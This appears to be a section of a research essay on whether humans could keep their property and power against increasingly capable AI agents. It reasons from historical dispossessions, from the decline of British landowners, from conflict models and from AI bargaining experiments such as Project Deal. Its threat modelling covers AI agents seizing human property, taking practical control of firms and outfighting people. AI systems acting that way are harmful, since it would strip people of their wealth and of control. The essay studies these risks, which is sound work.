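Written rights did not protect the Cherokee, who were as well placed as any Native American nation to rely on them. A 1791 treaty guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded. By the 1820s they had productive farms, a written constitution, a newspaper and lawyers who could argue before the Supreme Court. They also had many supporters in Congress.

Georgia wanted the Cherokee land, especially after prospectors found gold there. The state passed laws extending its authority over Cherokee territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which funded the exchange of eastern land for land west of the Mississippi. The House passed the bill 102 to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides.

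The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Marshall declined to hear the case because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. They effectively won a year later in *Worcester v. Georgia*, when the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. That case arose after Georgia imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokee without a state license.

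Georgia kept Worcester in prison until he accepted a pardon in 1833. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, and President Andrew Jackson, who favored removal, did nothing to make the state respect it. The ruling also limited only what Georgia could do, so the federal government was still free to negotiate for the land.

In 1835 federal officials found a small group of Cherokee willing to sign the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's eastern land for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The elected Cherokee government protested that the signers had no authority, but the Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people for the march west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

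The Cherokee case counts against the idea that a weak party's property is safe because the strong respect property among themselves. The Cherokee were partly inside the American legal system, yet white Georgians took their farms while still trusting their own deeds. But both votes were close, which suggests that the outcome was not inevitable. Legal standing and allies brought the Cherokee within a few votes of keeping their land for longer, closer than many other nations came.

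The removal also required signatures, and officials got them from people who had no authority to sign for the nation. Humans bargaining with AI agents would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because the agents could always find some people willing to sign.

### Did removal serve the United States?

Assadi, who expects AIs to preserve property rights out of self-interest, argues that removal was a mistake even from the American point of view. Under Jefferson's policy, the nations were to take up more intensive farming, which would let them live on less land and sell the rest. Assadi thinks this was working well for the Cherokee until Jackson abandoned it, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep whites off Cherokee land. The betrayal made other nations less willing to trust American offers and worsened the wars that followed.

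Some evidence supports this. The Seminole in Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. The war killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost tens of millions of dollars, several times what the government had promised the Cherokee for their land. A list of forces on Access Genealogy gives 41,122 soldiers for the Florida war and 3,926 for the operation against the Cherokee.

Jefferson's policy was less generous than Assadi's account suggests. In an 1803 letter to Harrison, Jefferson hoped that influential Native Americans would run up debts at government trading posts and have to sell land to pay them. Treaty terms were already getting harsher before Jackson took office in 1829. Nobody has measured how much the Cherokee removal in particular damaged later negotiations.

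More importantly, the people who demanded removal did not bear most of its cost. Georgians got the land, while taxpayers across the country paid for the soldiers. Removal could therefore be a bad bargain for the United States but a very good one for those pushing it. Anderson and McChesney explain the later wars the same way. If Assadi is right about the national interest, a strong side can rob a weak one even when the strong side as a whole loses by it. Humans would therefore need AI agents to stop any faction among them from seizing property at everyone else's expense, which the United States failed to do.

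### Tasmania and India

By contrast, Assadi thinks it was rational for the British to seize everything in Tasmania. In his account, Tasmanians had lost nearly all their technology during thousands of years of isolation and had no authorities the British could negotiate with. The British defeated them in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out.

Aboriginal Tasmanians killed about 200 colonists in the 1820s and early 1830s. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive them out, but the men captured only two people. The government then turned to negotiation. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, traveled among the remaining groups and persuaded them to stop fighting and move to an island in Bass Strait. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they understood this as a treaty that would allow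 them to return. They were unable to return, and most died on the island. Thousands of people in Tasmania today descend from Aboriginal families who survived elsewhere.

If that account is right, Tasmania is less of an exception than Assadi supposes. A tiny population with simple weapons did enough damage to make the colonists negotiate. It then lost everything because it gave up its only leverage in return for promises that nobody could enforce.

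Assadi's example of restraint is British India, where a much stronger power left most property in local hands. The main difference from North America was what the stronger side wanted. Britain governed hundreds of millions of Indians with a small number of its own people. It relied on Indian taxpayers for revenue and on Indian soldiers for most of its army, so emptying the land would have destroyed what made India valuable. American settlers wanted land to farm themselves. Europeans in North America who wanted furs from Native hunters had a reason to keep the hunters in business.

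Even in India, the British showed restraint after they met resistance. In the 1840s and 1850s they annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and in 1856 they took the large kingdom of Awadh. A year later much of the army in northern India rebelled. After suppressing the rebellion with heavy losses, the British government promised to respect the princes' rights and largely stopped annexing their states. Many princes then kept their positions until independence. They had both of the advantages that the Cherokee lacked by the 1830s, because Britain needed their cooperation and had just learned how much damage losing it could do.

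### Rights that courts enforced later

Old treaties have regained some force. In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission, which made awards in 58% of the about 550 claims it completed before closing in 1978. Lee found that awards, settlements and other later payments for land in the Louisiana Purchase came to more than $2.4 billion, compared with the original $188 million, before adjusting for inflation. But the commission couldn't return land and seldom paid interest, so someone who should have received $1 in 1850 usually got $1 a century later.

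The Sioux case shows how limited that remedy was. An 1868 treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. After gold was found there, the government cut off their food until some of them agreed to give up more than 7 million acres. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of nearly $106 million. The Sioux refused the money because they want the land, and the unclaimed fund had grown to more than $1.3 billion by the time Lee wrote.

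Other rulings restored rights that were more useful than money. Washington State had spent decades arresting Native fishermen. In 1974 a federal judge held that treaties from the 1850s entitled nations in the western part of the state to up to half of the harvestable salmon passing through their traditional fishing grounds.

The largest victory came in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man convicted in a state court, argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him because the crimes took place on the Creek reservation. Oklahoma replied that the reservation had ceased to exist long ago. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for McGirt because Congress had promised the land to the Creek in the 1830s and had never clearly abolished the reservation. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "We hold the government to its word." Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to other nations, including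 the Cherokee, and much of eastern Oklahoma became reservation land for purposes of criminal law.

The stronger side can still weaken or end these rights. Congress can end a reservation by passing a clear enough law. In 2022 the Court narrowed the effect of *McGirt* by letting Oklahoma prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. *McGirt* transferred no private land, so it was much easier to enforce than a ruling that Tulsa's homeowners had to leave would have been.

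Still, the nations could rely on the treaties in 2020 only because they had signed them and still existed as nations. That is a reason to put human claims in writing early and preserve the institutions that could press them, though this would not guarantee that anyone honored the claims later. Native Americans living on reservations did not become citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting for decades after that. By the time of the salmon and *McGirt* rulings, they could vote, and many other Americans had come to regard the seizures as wrong. AI agents might develop a similar respect for old promises, but if they did so without needing anything from people, that respect would come from their alignment rather than from human bargaining power.

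In some ways, people would start from a better position than the nations did. AI agents would first operate under laws that people wrote, and people own nearly everything. People would also face no equivalent of smallpox unless someone made one. The parallel is closest for AI agents that want land and energy for themselves and have little use for human work, because American settlers had much the same relationship with the nations. Agents that depended on people as Britain depended on the people of India would have more reason for restraint.

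The greatest difference may be that the gap in power took decades to open in North America and could open much faster with AI. The Creek waited 113 years after Oklahoma became a state for a court to recognize their reservation, and by then other people owned most of the land inside it. A remedy that slow would be of little use to people whose position had changed completely in a few years.

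## The record of landowners after the Industrial Revolution

British landowners in the nineteenth century ran their government and nobody conquered them, whereas Native American nations had to defend their land against a government they didn't control. The landowners lived on rent, as people might if AI agents did the work, and they had owned most of the country's capital since before there were factories. Over the next century they lost nearly all their power but kept much of their money.

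In 1873 a government survey found that 4,000 lords and gentlemen owned half of England, according to Countryfile's *From the royal family to Danish billionaires*. Across the United Kingdom, about 7,000 families owned around four fifths of the land. Hereditary peers dominated the House of Lords, which could block any bill, and in 1897 60% of the members of the House of Commons still came from landed families. By then farming produced less than a tenth of national income, down from about a fifth in 1850, so landowners had kept their hold on politics even after their land lost much of its economic importance.

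### How they lost the state

Landowners gave up control in stages. The Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 extended the vote from a small minority to about 60% of men. After 1872 the secret ballot made it harder for landlords to punish tenants who voted against them. In 1894 Parliament created a single estate duty, a tax on property left at death, with a top rate of 8%.

The decisive fight began in 1909, when the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes to pay for welfare programs. The Lords blocked the budget for a year. The government answered with the Parliament Act of 1911, which ended the Lords' veto over budgets and let them only delay most other bills. The peers passed the act, by 131 votes to 114, because the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote them if they refused. Their veto gave them little leverage once the other side could add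 voters. Human votes would have the same weakness if AI agents could vote and copy themselves.

Landowners sold estates on a huge scale after the First World War. A common estimate, which some historians think is too high, is that a quarter of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921. Tenant farmers bought much of this land. Land yielded about 3% a year in the 1920s and securities yielded 7 or 8%, so a family could double its income by selling its estate and investing the proceeds, but it gave up its tenants and local influence.

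Landowners kept their last formal power, hereditary seats in the House of Lords, for much longer. A 1999 law removed 667 hereditary peers and let 92 stay (*House of Lords Act 1999*, 2026). Those who remained lost their seats on April 29, 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government removed hereditary peers from the House of Lords?* (2026). In *From aristocracy to ‘assetocracy’*, Macartney (2026) examines the wealth of the life peers who now fill the chamber and asks how far the reform changed who holds power.

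### What happened to the money

The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of personal wealth before the First World War and about 16% by 1980, according to Alvaredo, Atkinson and Morelli (2018), in *Top wealth shares in the UK over more than a century*. Measured by what people left at death, the top 1%'s share fell by 48.7 percentage points between 1914 and 1979, and the war years account for only 10.5 of those points. The top 1%'s share has risen since the mid-1980s.

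These figures cover all kinds of rich people. The best evidence on hereditary peers alone comes from probate records, which value what people owned when they died. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that, in today's money, the average peer left more than £20 million in the early 1900s, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. On average, peers have stayed in the richest 1% throughout.

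Most other people got much richer in the same period. Average income in Britain has grown roughly fivefold since 1910, so a fortune of £15 million today is about 15% as large relative to average income as one of £20 million was then. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), Bond and Morton also find that peers' fortunes have returned to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to the rest of the economy. In *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* (2023), they add that only the wealthiest peers shared in the recent recovery.

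Historians used to date the decline to the 1870s, when cheap American grain pushed down farm rents. Bond and Morton find no fall in peers' wealth at that time, and in their later paper they date the start of the decline to the period between the world wars. Peers were therefore still about as rich as they had ever been when they lost their veto in 1911, which is strong evidence that great wealth doesn't guarantee political power.

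The records omit wealth held in trusts and most land held in family settlements. Bond and Morton cite an estimate that hidden wealth explains 20 to 32% of the measured decline among the richest Britons up to 1992. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimates that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30% of England, according to *New Book*, TLIO's notice on his *Who Owns England?*. The true figure could be higher, because the land register doesn't list the owners of 17% of England and Wales.

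### Why owning the capital might not be enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses this history to argue that people could enter the age of AI owning all the capital and still lose control of the economy, even if nobody stole anything from them.

Landowners lost ground partly because the most valuable kinds of capital changed. Before industrialization, capital was mostly farmland, whose yield was well known and varied little. Factories and railways were riskier but could grow far faster, so industrialists who started with little could overtake families who had owned land for centuries. AI may likewise create assets that hardly exist today, and the people who own most of today's capital won't necessarily own them.

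Landowners could in principle have bought a share of every new business. Millidge thinks this is very hard to do when an economy is changing quickly, because most of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily identify or buy into. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they needed little money from landowners. A modern index fund similarly misses most startups because it holds large listed companies.

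Owners also can't charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Suppose a landowner has three identical sites, and three factory builders value a site at 100, 60 and 30. A landowner who knew these values could charge each builder the full amount and collect 190. A landowner who has to set a single price does best at 60, which brings in 120 from two tenants and leaves the first builder with a gain of 40. That builder can invest the 40 and may eventually stop needing a landlord. Medieval landlords lost less this way because they knew what each field could produce and set the rent to match. AI agents would probably know far more about their own businesses than human investors would.

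The last reason is that legal ownership does not guarantee control. Shareholders in a large company know much less about it than its managers do, and each has less reason to pay attention. If AI agents managed companies, thought faster than the shareholders and worked in industries that people barely understood, people could lose practical control of the companies long before they lost legal ownership.

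Millidge doesn't expect this to make people poor, because the economy would grow so much that most people would probably live far better than today. Similarly, a moderately rich person with a country house may now live better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. So that people also keep control, Millidge would prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people.

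### Losing one percent at a time

Millidge argues that owners in a growing economy can't keep their share unless they capture literally all of the new value. If they lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, what remains is:

owners' share after n rounds = 0.99ⁿ

After 69 rounds, this comes to about half. The table shows how quickly larger losses add up.

| Share lost each round | Rounds until owners hold half | Rounds until owners hold a tenth |
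|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 229 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 or 4 |

Millidge suspects that owners today keep less than half of the value in each round, which would put real economies near the bottom of the table. Faster growth also shortens the rounds. A 1% loss per round halves the owners' share in 69 years if each round lasts a year, but in less than six years if each lasts a month.

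The owners still get richer as long as the economy grows by slightly more than 1% a round. With growth of 10% a round, an economy of 100 reaches about 72,000 after 69 rounds, and the owners' half of it is about 360 times what they began with.

The result depends heavily on what the 1% is taken from. The table applies if owners lose 1% of everything they own. Their share falls much more slowly if they lose only 1% of each round's gains. With growth of 10%, they would then keep 99.9% of their share each round, and their share would take about 760 rounds to halve.

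The formula also assumes that owners never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose that they lose 1% of their share each round but regain 1% of the newcomers' share, for example through a tax. Their share then falls toward a half and levels off. If they regain 3%, it levels off at three quarters. Millidge's conclusion that a shrinking share is mathematically unavoidable therefore depends on this assumption. Millidge does think that people's political power would probably outlast their economic power and that governments might share out much of the new wealth. Whether people could keep a fixed share of the economy would then depend on whether they could keep taxing the agents that were overtaking them.

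### How well Britain fits

Britain's history supports Millidge on the outcome. Landowners there owned most of the capital, but became a minor economic force in about a century, mostly without violence, and the surviving members of their class are still rich. *Aristocracy and Inequality in Italy, 1861-1931* (A'Hearn, Chianese and Vecchi, 2020) also describes the Italian nobility as a declining economic force in those years.

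The idea that landowners lost out mainly because they missed the new industries fits the evidence less well. If it were right, peers should have fallen far behind other rich people. *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018* finds that peers' fortunes broadly followed those of the richest 1%, though peers' fortunes fell somewhat faster relative to average income. Bond and Morton infer that peers had already moved much of their wealth out of land by the late 1800s. That inference is weaker, because it rests partly on peers' fortunes not following farmland prices, and the data on those fortunes leave out most of the land.

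Peers also kept pace partly because governments gave hereditary titles to wealthy businessmen, whose fortunes hid the decline of older families between the wars. Newcomers who could have replaced the aristocracy often wanted to join it, and landowners could marry into their families or sit on their companies' boards. AI agents would have no obvious reason to want human titles or relatives. The probate series begins in 1858, so it can't show how much ground landowners had already lost to the first industrialists.

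Taxes probably did more of the damage after 1914. The top rate of estate duty rose to 20% in 1910, 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. Paying 40% once every 30 years takes as much from a family as losing 1.7% of its wealth a year, and paying 80% is equivalent to losing about 5% a year. Few families lost that much, because the top rates applied only to the largest estates and the rich found ways to avoid them. But peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase left nearly £10 million less on average, in today's money, than those who had inherited just before. Other things changed after the war too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tax.

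Landowners no longer controlled the Parliament that passed these taxes. Their land lost its economic importance first, then they lost control of the state, and their personal fortunes shrank last. If people living among AI agents lost their position in the same order, large bank balances might give them false comfort.

Humans might also have less time to adjust than landowners did. Britain's economy grew roughly fivefold in the 79 years between the first Reform Act and the Parliament Act. At the 18% a year that Korinek and Suh simulate for an economy with AGI, the same growth would take about ten years. Landowners had several generations to move their money and get used to their new position, though political change may not speed up as much as growth does.

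### Landowners who had to give up their land

Irish landowners lost their land much faster than English landowners did. Many belonged to the same class as the English landowners, and some owned land in both countries. In 1870 only 3% of Irish farmers owned their farms, and the rest were tenants. From 1879 tenants organized rent strikes and refused to deal with landlords who evicted people. A series of Land Acts then strengthened tenants' rights and helped them buy their farms. Under the act of 1903, the government lent tenants the purchase price and paid landlords a 12% bonus for selling. The new Irish state made the remaining sales compulsory in 1923. By 1929, 97.4% of farmers owned their land.

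A loss of 1% a year would have left the landlords with about 55% of their land after those 59 years. New kinds of capital explain little of the difference, since the tenants went on farming the same fields. Rent is worth only what an owner can collect, and Irish landlords depended on a distant government to evict tenants who wouldn't pay. Once evictions became too much trouble, the government preferred to buy the landlords out. The landlords lost their position in the countryside but got money they could invest elsewhere.

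Russian peasants began seizing estates in 1917, and in November the new Bolshevik government abolished private estates without compensating the owners. The army could not have protected the owners, because most of its soldiers were peasants who wanted the land themselves.

Landowners in Britain, and to some extent in Ireland, kept their wealth after losing power because the people who took over still wanted property to be secure, and many of them owned some themselves. Whether AI agents would want the same depends on the arguments about property as a convention among the strong. In Russia the new rulers rejected private estates altogether, so landowners could not have protected their wealth through any choice of investments inside the country.

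### If the newcomers are property

Trammell and Patel (2025) expect owners to do much better. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, they argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when that happened, or to their heirs, unless governments redistribute it.

In their account, two things have so far kept old fortunes from taking over. As rich people accumulated capital, each extra machine was worth less without more workers to run it, so returns fell and wages rose. New firms also made their founders and early employees rich, so the gains didn't all go to people who already had money. Full automation would remove both protections, because machines would no longer need workers and the founder of a new firm could be an AI that someone owned and could leave to their children.

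Trammell and Patel differ most from Millidge on whether the newcomers can own property, as they can in Millidge's account. People would lose their share of wealth mainly through AIs keeping what they earn. This can't happen if AIs are property, because their earnings then belong to their owners. A reader's comment on Trammell and Patel's essay cites Millidge and predicts that AIs will eventually own most capital. Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, propose giving AIs property rights for the sake of peace, but this would make it much harder for people to keep their share.

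Even with no leak, people would need to save and invest as well as the agents to keep their share of wealth. Trammell and Patel note that shares hold steady only if everyone faces the same taxes, saves at the same rate, earns the same returns and avoids sudden losses. Suppose people own 99% of all capital, AI agents own 1%, and every investment returns 10% a year. If people spend half of their returns and the agents spend nothing, the agents own half of all capital after about 99 years. By then, people are about 125 times richer than at the start. Thompson expects digital agents to be very patient, and Trammell and Patel note that AIs may find it easier than people to commit to a plan. If so, the reasoning that favors today's richest investors would favor the agents over even those investors.

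Most people would not start in a good position anyway. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which would be of little use in an automated economy. Small investors can't easily buy into private firms, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income. Trammell and Patel think that share would rise a great deal if robot factories and solar panels filled the planet, but that it may stay low for a long time. Landowners could therefore still be waiting for high rents while the owners of machines became much richer than they were.

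Trammell and Patel want a steep worldwide tax on capital to prevent this, and they explain why it would be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new money into the other. The second country would have twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade if returns were 5% a year, but after one year if they were 100%. A country that attracted most of the world's capital this way might soon be too strong for the others to punish.

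The tax also depends on people controlling the state. British landowners lost that control to people whose work the economy needed, and in an automated economy the AI agents would do that work. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive anyway, because the ability to destroy is also a form of power and could remain widely shared. They suggest that, with some imagination, societies could give people enough destructive power to demand a say without letting them destroy the world.

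The same reader objects that engineered viruses, Trammell and Patel's example, threaten people much more than they threaten a government that runs on machines. If such threats did work, that government would have a reason to want fewer people living freely. Britain's landowners posed no such threat after 1911, and those who succeeded them in power could safely let them keep their houses.

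## Experiments on bargaining between unequal parties

British landowners faced new industries, new voters and new taxes within a few decades, so it is hard to tell how much each hurt them. An experiment can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Several recent experiments vary the capability of the AI system that bargains on someone's behalf, while older ones give people unequal resources and let them fight over what they produce.

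### A market run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the AI company set up for its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco each got $100 to spend. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The answers became the instructions for 69 Claude agents, one per person. For a week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the messaging platform Slack, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

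The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Their owners then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic also ran three other markets with the same employees and goods. The real market and one of the others used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed.

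People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a large difference given that the average person in the real market took part in about five. Items that Opus offered were also seven percentage points more likely to sell, though that difference could have been due to chance.

Opus also got higher prices, by an average of $3.64 per item across the 44 items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other. For a lab-grown ruby, Haiku started at $40 and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35. Opus started at $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

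Anthropic estimated from all 782 deals in the four markets that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each effect was 12 or 13% of the average price of about $20. The estimates may be a little high, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

The instructions people gave their agents mattered much less than the model. Participants who told their agents to bargain hard were no more likely to sell, and they got no significantly better deals once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

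### Losing without noticing

The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Twenty-eight employees had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce.

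The evidence that people didn't notice is weaker than the evidence on prices. The experiment had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a real preference for Opus, and the average could be close to 4 even if some deals were unfair in opposite directions. But participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. Ordinary customers would see only their own deal, so they would find it even harder to tell that a better agent could have got them more.

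The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and were trading cheap things with colleagues. One asked Claude to be nice and not haggle. People might check their agents more carefully if they were selling a house, but a company on the other side might also try harder to exploit a weak agent. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

Everyone in this market could keep their money and belongings if talks failed, so failing to reach a deal left them as well off as if they had never bargained. Having a weaker agent therefore reduced people's gains from trade but didn't threaten what they already had.

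### Weaker models against stronger ones

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses at realistic prices. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Replacing the seller with one of three weaker models lowered the average price by another 7 to 14%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model instead raised it by only 1 or 2%.

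A price cut reduces the seller's profit by a much larger percentage than it reduces the price, because the cost of the goods stays the same. If a seller paid 70 for something and a weak agent sells it for 81 instead of 94, the price falls by 14% but the profit falls by more than half.

Some weak agents also broke their instructions. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases. Other buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price.

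In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer got 35% of the gains from trade when GPT-5.2 was the seller, and 52% when GPT-5.2 was the buyer. The side with the better model therefore did better in both roles, but the weaker side still got between a third and a half of the gains.

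Older models did much worse. In 36% of negotiations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one side accepted a contract on which it could expect to lose money, although its instructions forbade this. This never happened when the most capable models played against copies of themselves. But *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, found that they also took losing deals and failed to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides.

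### What mattered more than ability

The more capable model did not always get the better deal. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was among the most capable models that Liang and Xu tested, but as a seller it kept only 27% of the gains against the leading models of OpenAI and Google. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early on but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

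Patience had the largest measured effect on the split. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting. A patient side valued a deal in the next round at 90% of the same deal now, and an impatient side at 40%. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the gains when only they were patient and about 26% when only the seller was. That gap of roughly 40 percentage points is more than twice the effect of swapping the two models. Patience still accounted for only about 14% of the variation in how agents divided the gains, because the factors in the experiment's design left most of it unexplained.

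A weak party that can wait may therefore do well even if its negotiator is mediocre. People with savings and secure homes could wait, but people who need this month's rent could not. Thompson expects digital agents to be more patient than either group.

The agents also divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts for perfectly rational players. Buyers got 40% when only the seller was patient, compared with a predicted share of about 13%, and 71% when only the buyer was patient, compared with a predicted 91%. Liang and Xu don't identify the cause. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* attributes some bargaining failures to training that rewards agreeableness, and develops a way to train better negotiators. If companies train agents to bargain harder, the weaker side may lose this accidental protection.

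Simple rules have had mixed results. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with small budgets got larger discounts, partly because a firm limit rules out expensive deals. But the weakest agents broke their limits most often when the budget was low. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) put eight language models into a simulated job market with two workers that always bid a fixed share of the posted budget, one 90% and the other 80%. Most of the models earned more than both of these workers, which couldn't adapt when their competitors did.

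### The paradox of power

These agents could not attack one another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argues in *The Dark Side of the Force* that economists have paid too little attention to conflict, because people can make a living by taking what others produce as well as by producing things to trade. In 1991 he proposed that the poorer side in such struggles often gains ground on the richer one, and called this the paradox of power. Most of what the two sides fight over comes from the rich side, so the poor side can win a lot by fighting and loses little by producing less.

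In a simple version of the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which they divide according to how hard they fight:

poor side's share = (poor side's effort)ᵐ ÷ [(poor side's effort)ᵐ + (rich side's effort)ᵐ]

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. A side that fights twice as hard as the other gets two thirds of the pool if m is 1, and sixteen seventeenths if m is 4. The table shows what happens when each side makes its best choice given what the other does.

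| Resources (poor, rich) | Conditions | Effort spent fighting (poor, rich) | Final income (poor, rich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 70 | m = 1 | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| 10, 90 | m = 1 | 10, 21.6 | 21.6, 46.8 |
| 30, 70 | m = 4 | 30, 37.5 | 9.4, 23.1 |
| 30, 70 | m = 1, and the rich side's effort counts ten times | 30, 11.8 | 11.8, 46.4 |

With resources of 30 and 70 and m at 1, both sides put 25 into fighting and end up with an income of 25 each. The poor side has caught up with its rival, but it could have produced 30 alone. A side that starts with only 10 ends up with more than twice that by fighting. When fighting is more decisive, the rich side gets 71% of the income, slightly more than its 70% share of the resources.

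*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the theory in 24 experiments with 279 people. Players chose between contributing to a joint product and fighting for a larger share of it, with the decisiveness of fighting set at one of two levels. Some players kept the same partner, while others got a random partner each round.

Most players fought even though both sides would have earned more by cooperating, much as the theory predicts for purely self-interested people. Players who kept the same partner cooperated somewhat more. Cooperation had also risen overall by the sixteenth round, which Durham and colleagues take as a sign that some players were learning to cooperate.

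Clarke and Sopher (2017), in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, report that the results also supported the paradox of power. In their 2008 summary, *The Paradox of Power*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith caution that the richer side does gain ground once conflict is decisive enough. They also think the paradox helps explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor, since poorer groups have more reason to press for it.

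### Why being poorer differs from being less capable

A rich player in these games could put in more effort, but each unit of effort was equally effective for both sides. Much more capable AI agents would have better plans, better information and probably better weapons, so each unit of their effort would be more effective. In the table's last row, the stronger side's effort is ten times as effective. The poor side then puts everything into fighting and gets 11.8 instead of 25, while the stronger side needs less than half as much effort as before. If the stronger side's effort were a hundred times as effective, the poor side would get about 4.

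The paradox could work against people, because they would start out as the richer side. If people have 90 units, AIs have 10, and the AIs' effort counts ten times as much, people end up with about 14 units in this model and the AIs with about 38. The AIs would have more reason to fight and more ability to win. This fits Assadi's worry about AIs that own nothing, though the model leaves out courts, treaties and any chance to settle peacefully.

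In an experiment by Clarke and Sopher, two players each divided their units between defense and a joint fund, which they then bargained over. In some sessions both players had five units, and in others one had seven and the other three. If they couldn't agree, a random draw gave the whole fund to one of them, and a player's defense spending improved that player's odds. Most players spent more on defense than the theory predicted, but many compromised even when the draw would have earned them more on average. Clarke and Sopher found signs that players disliked risk and that better-off players were generous, but AI agents might have neither trait.

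Outside help may also reduce conflict. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) found that unequal fighting strength made conflict more likely when players chose their own demands. When players instead responded to an outside proposal, inequality did not affect the likelihood of conflict. A mediator could help people and AIs in the same way if both accepted its proposals, but a side that expected to win easily would have less reason to accept an even split.

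### A capable agent for the weaker party

People may not have to bargain with AI agents by themselves. In Project Deal, a person with no special skill did better because a more capable model acted for them. If good agents became cheap, they could give ordinary people much of the negotiating ability that companies have. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) suggests that cheap agents could also let small firms do work that used to require many employees, though large firms could still afford to run more agents.

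*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes two proposed remedies for differences in capability between people's agents. One is to give everyone a basic agent. The other is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability, which would protect weak agents but might cut them off from useful trading partners. According to the paper, the problem will probably not be easy to solve, but agents are likely to help people against online platforms, which now have great power over their users.

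Agents can also help people by finding better partners. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents for simulated customers searched for businesses and then dealt with the businesses' agents. Customers did best when their agents received a list of the three most suitable businesses, with results close to the best possible. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models add an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money. Such a check would stop the worst deals, but it would have let Haiku sell the ruby for $35 if the owner was willing to accept that price.

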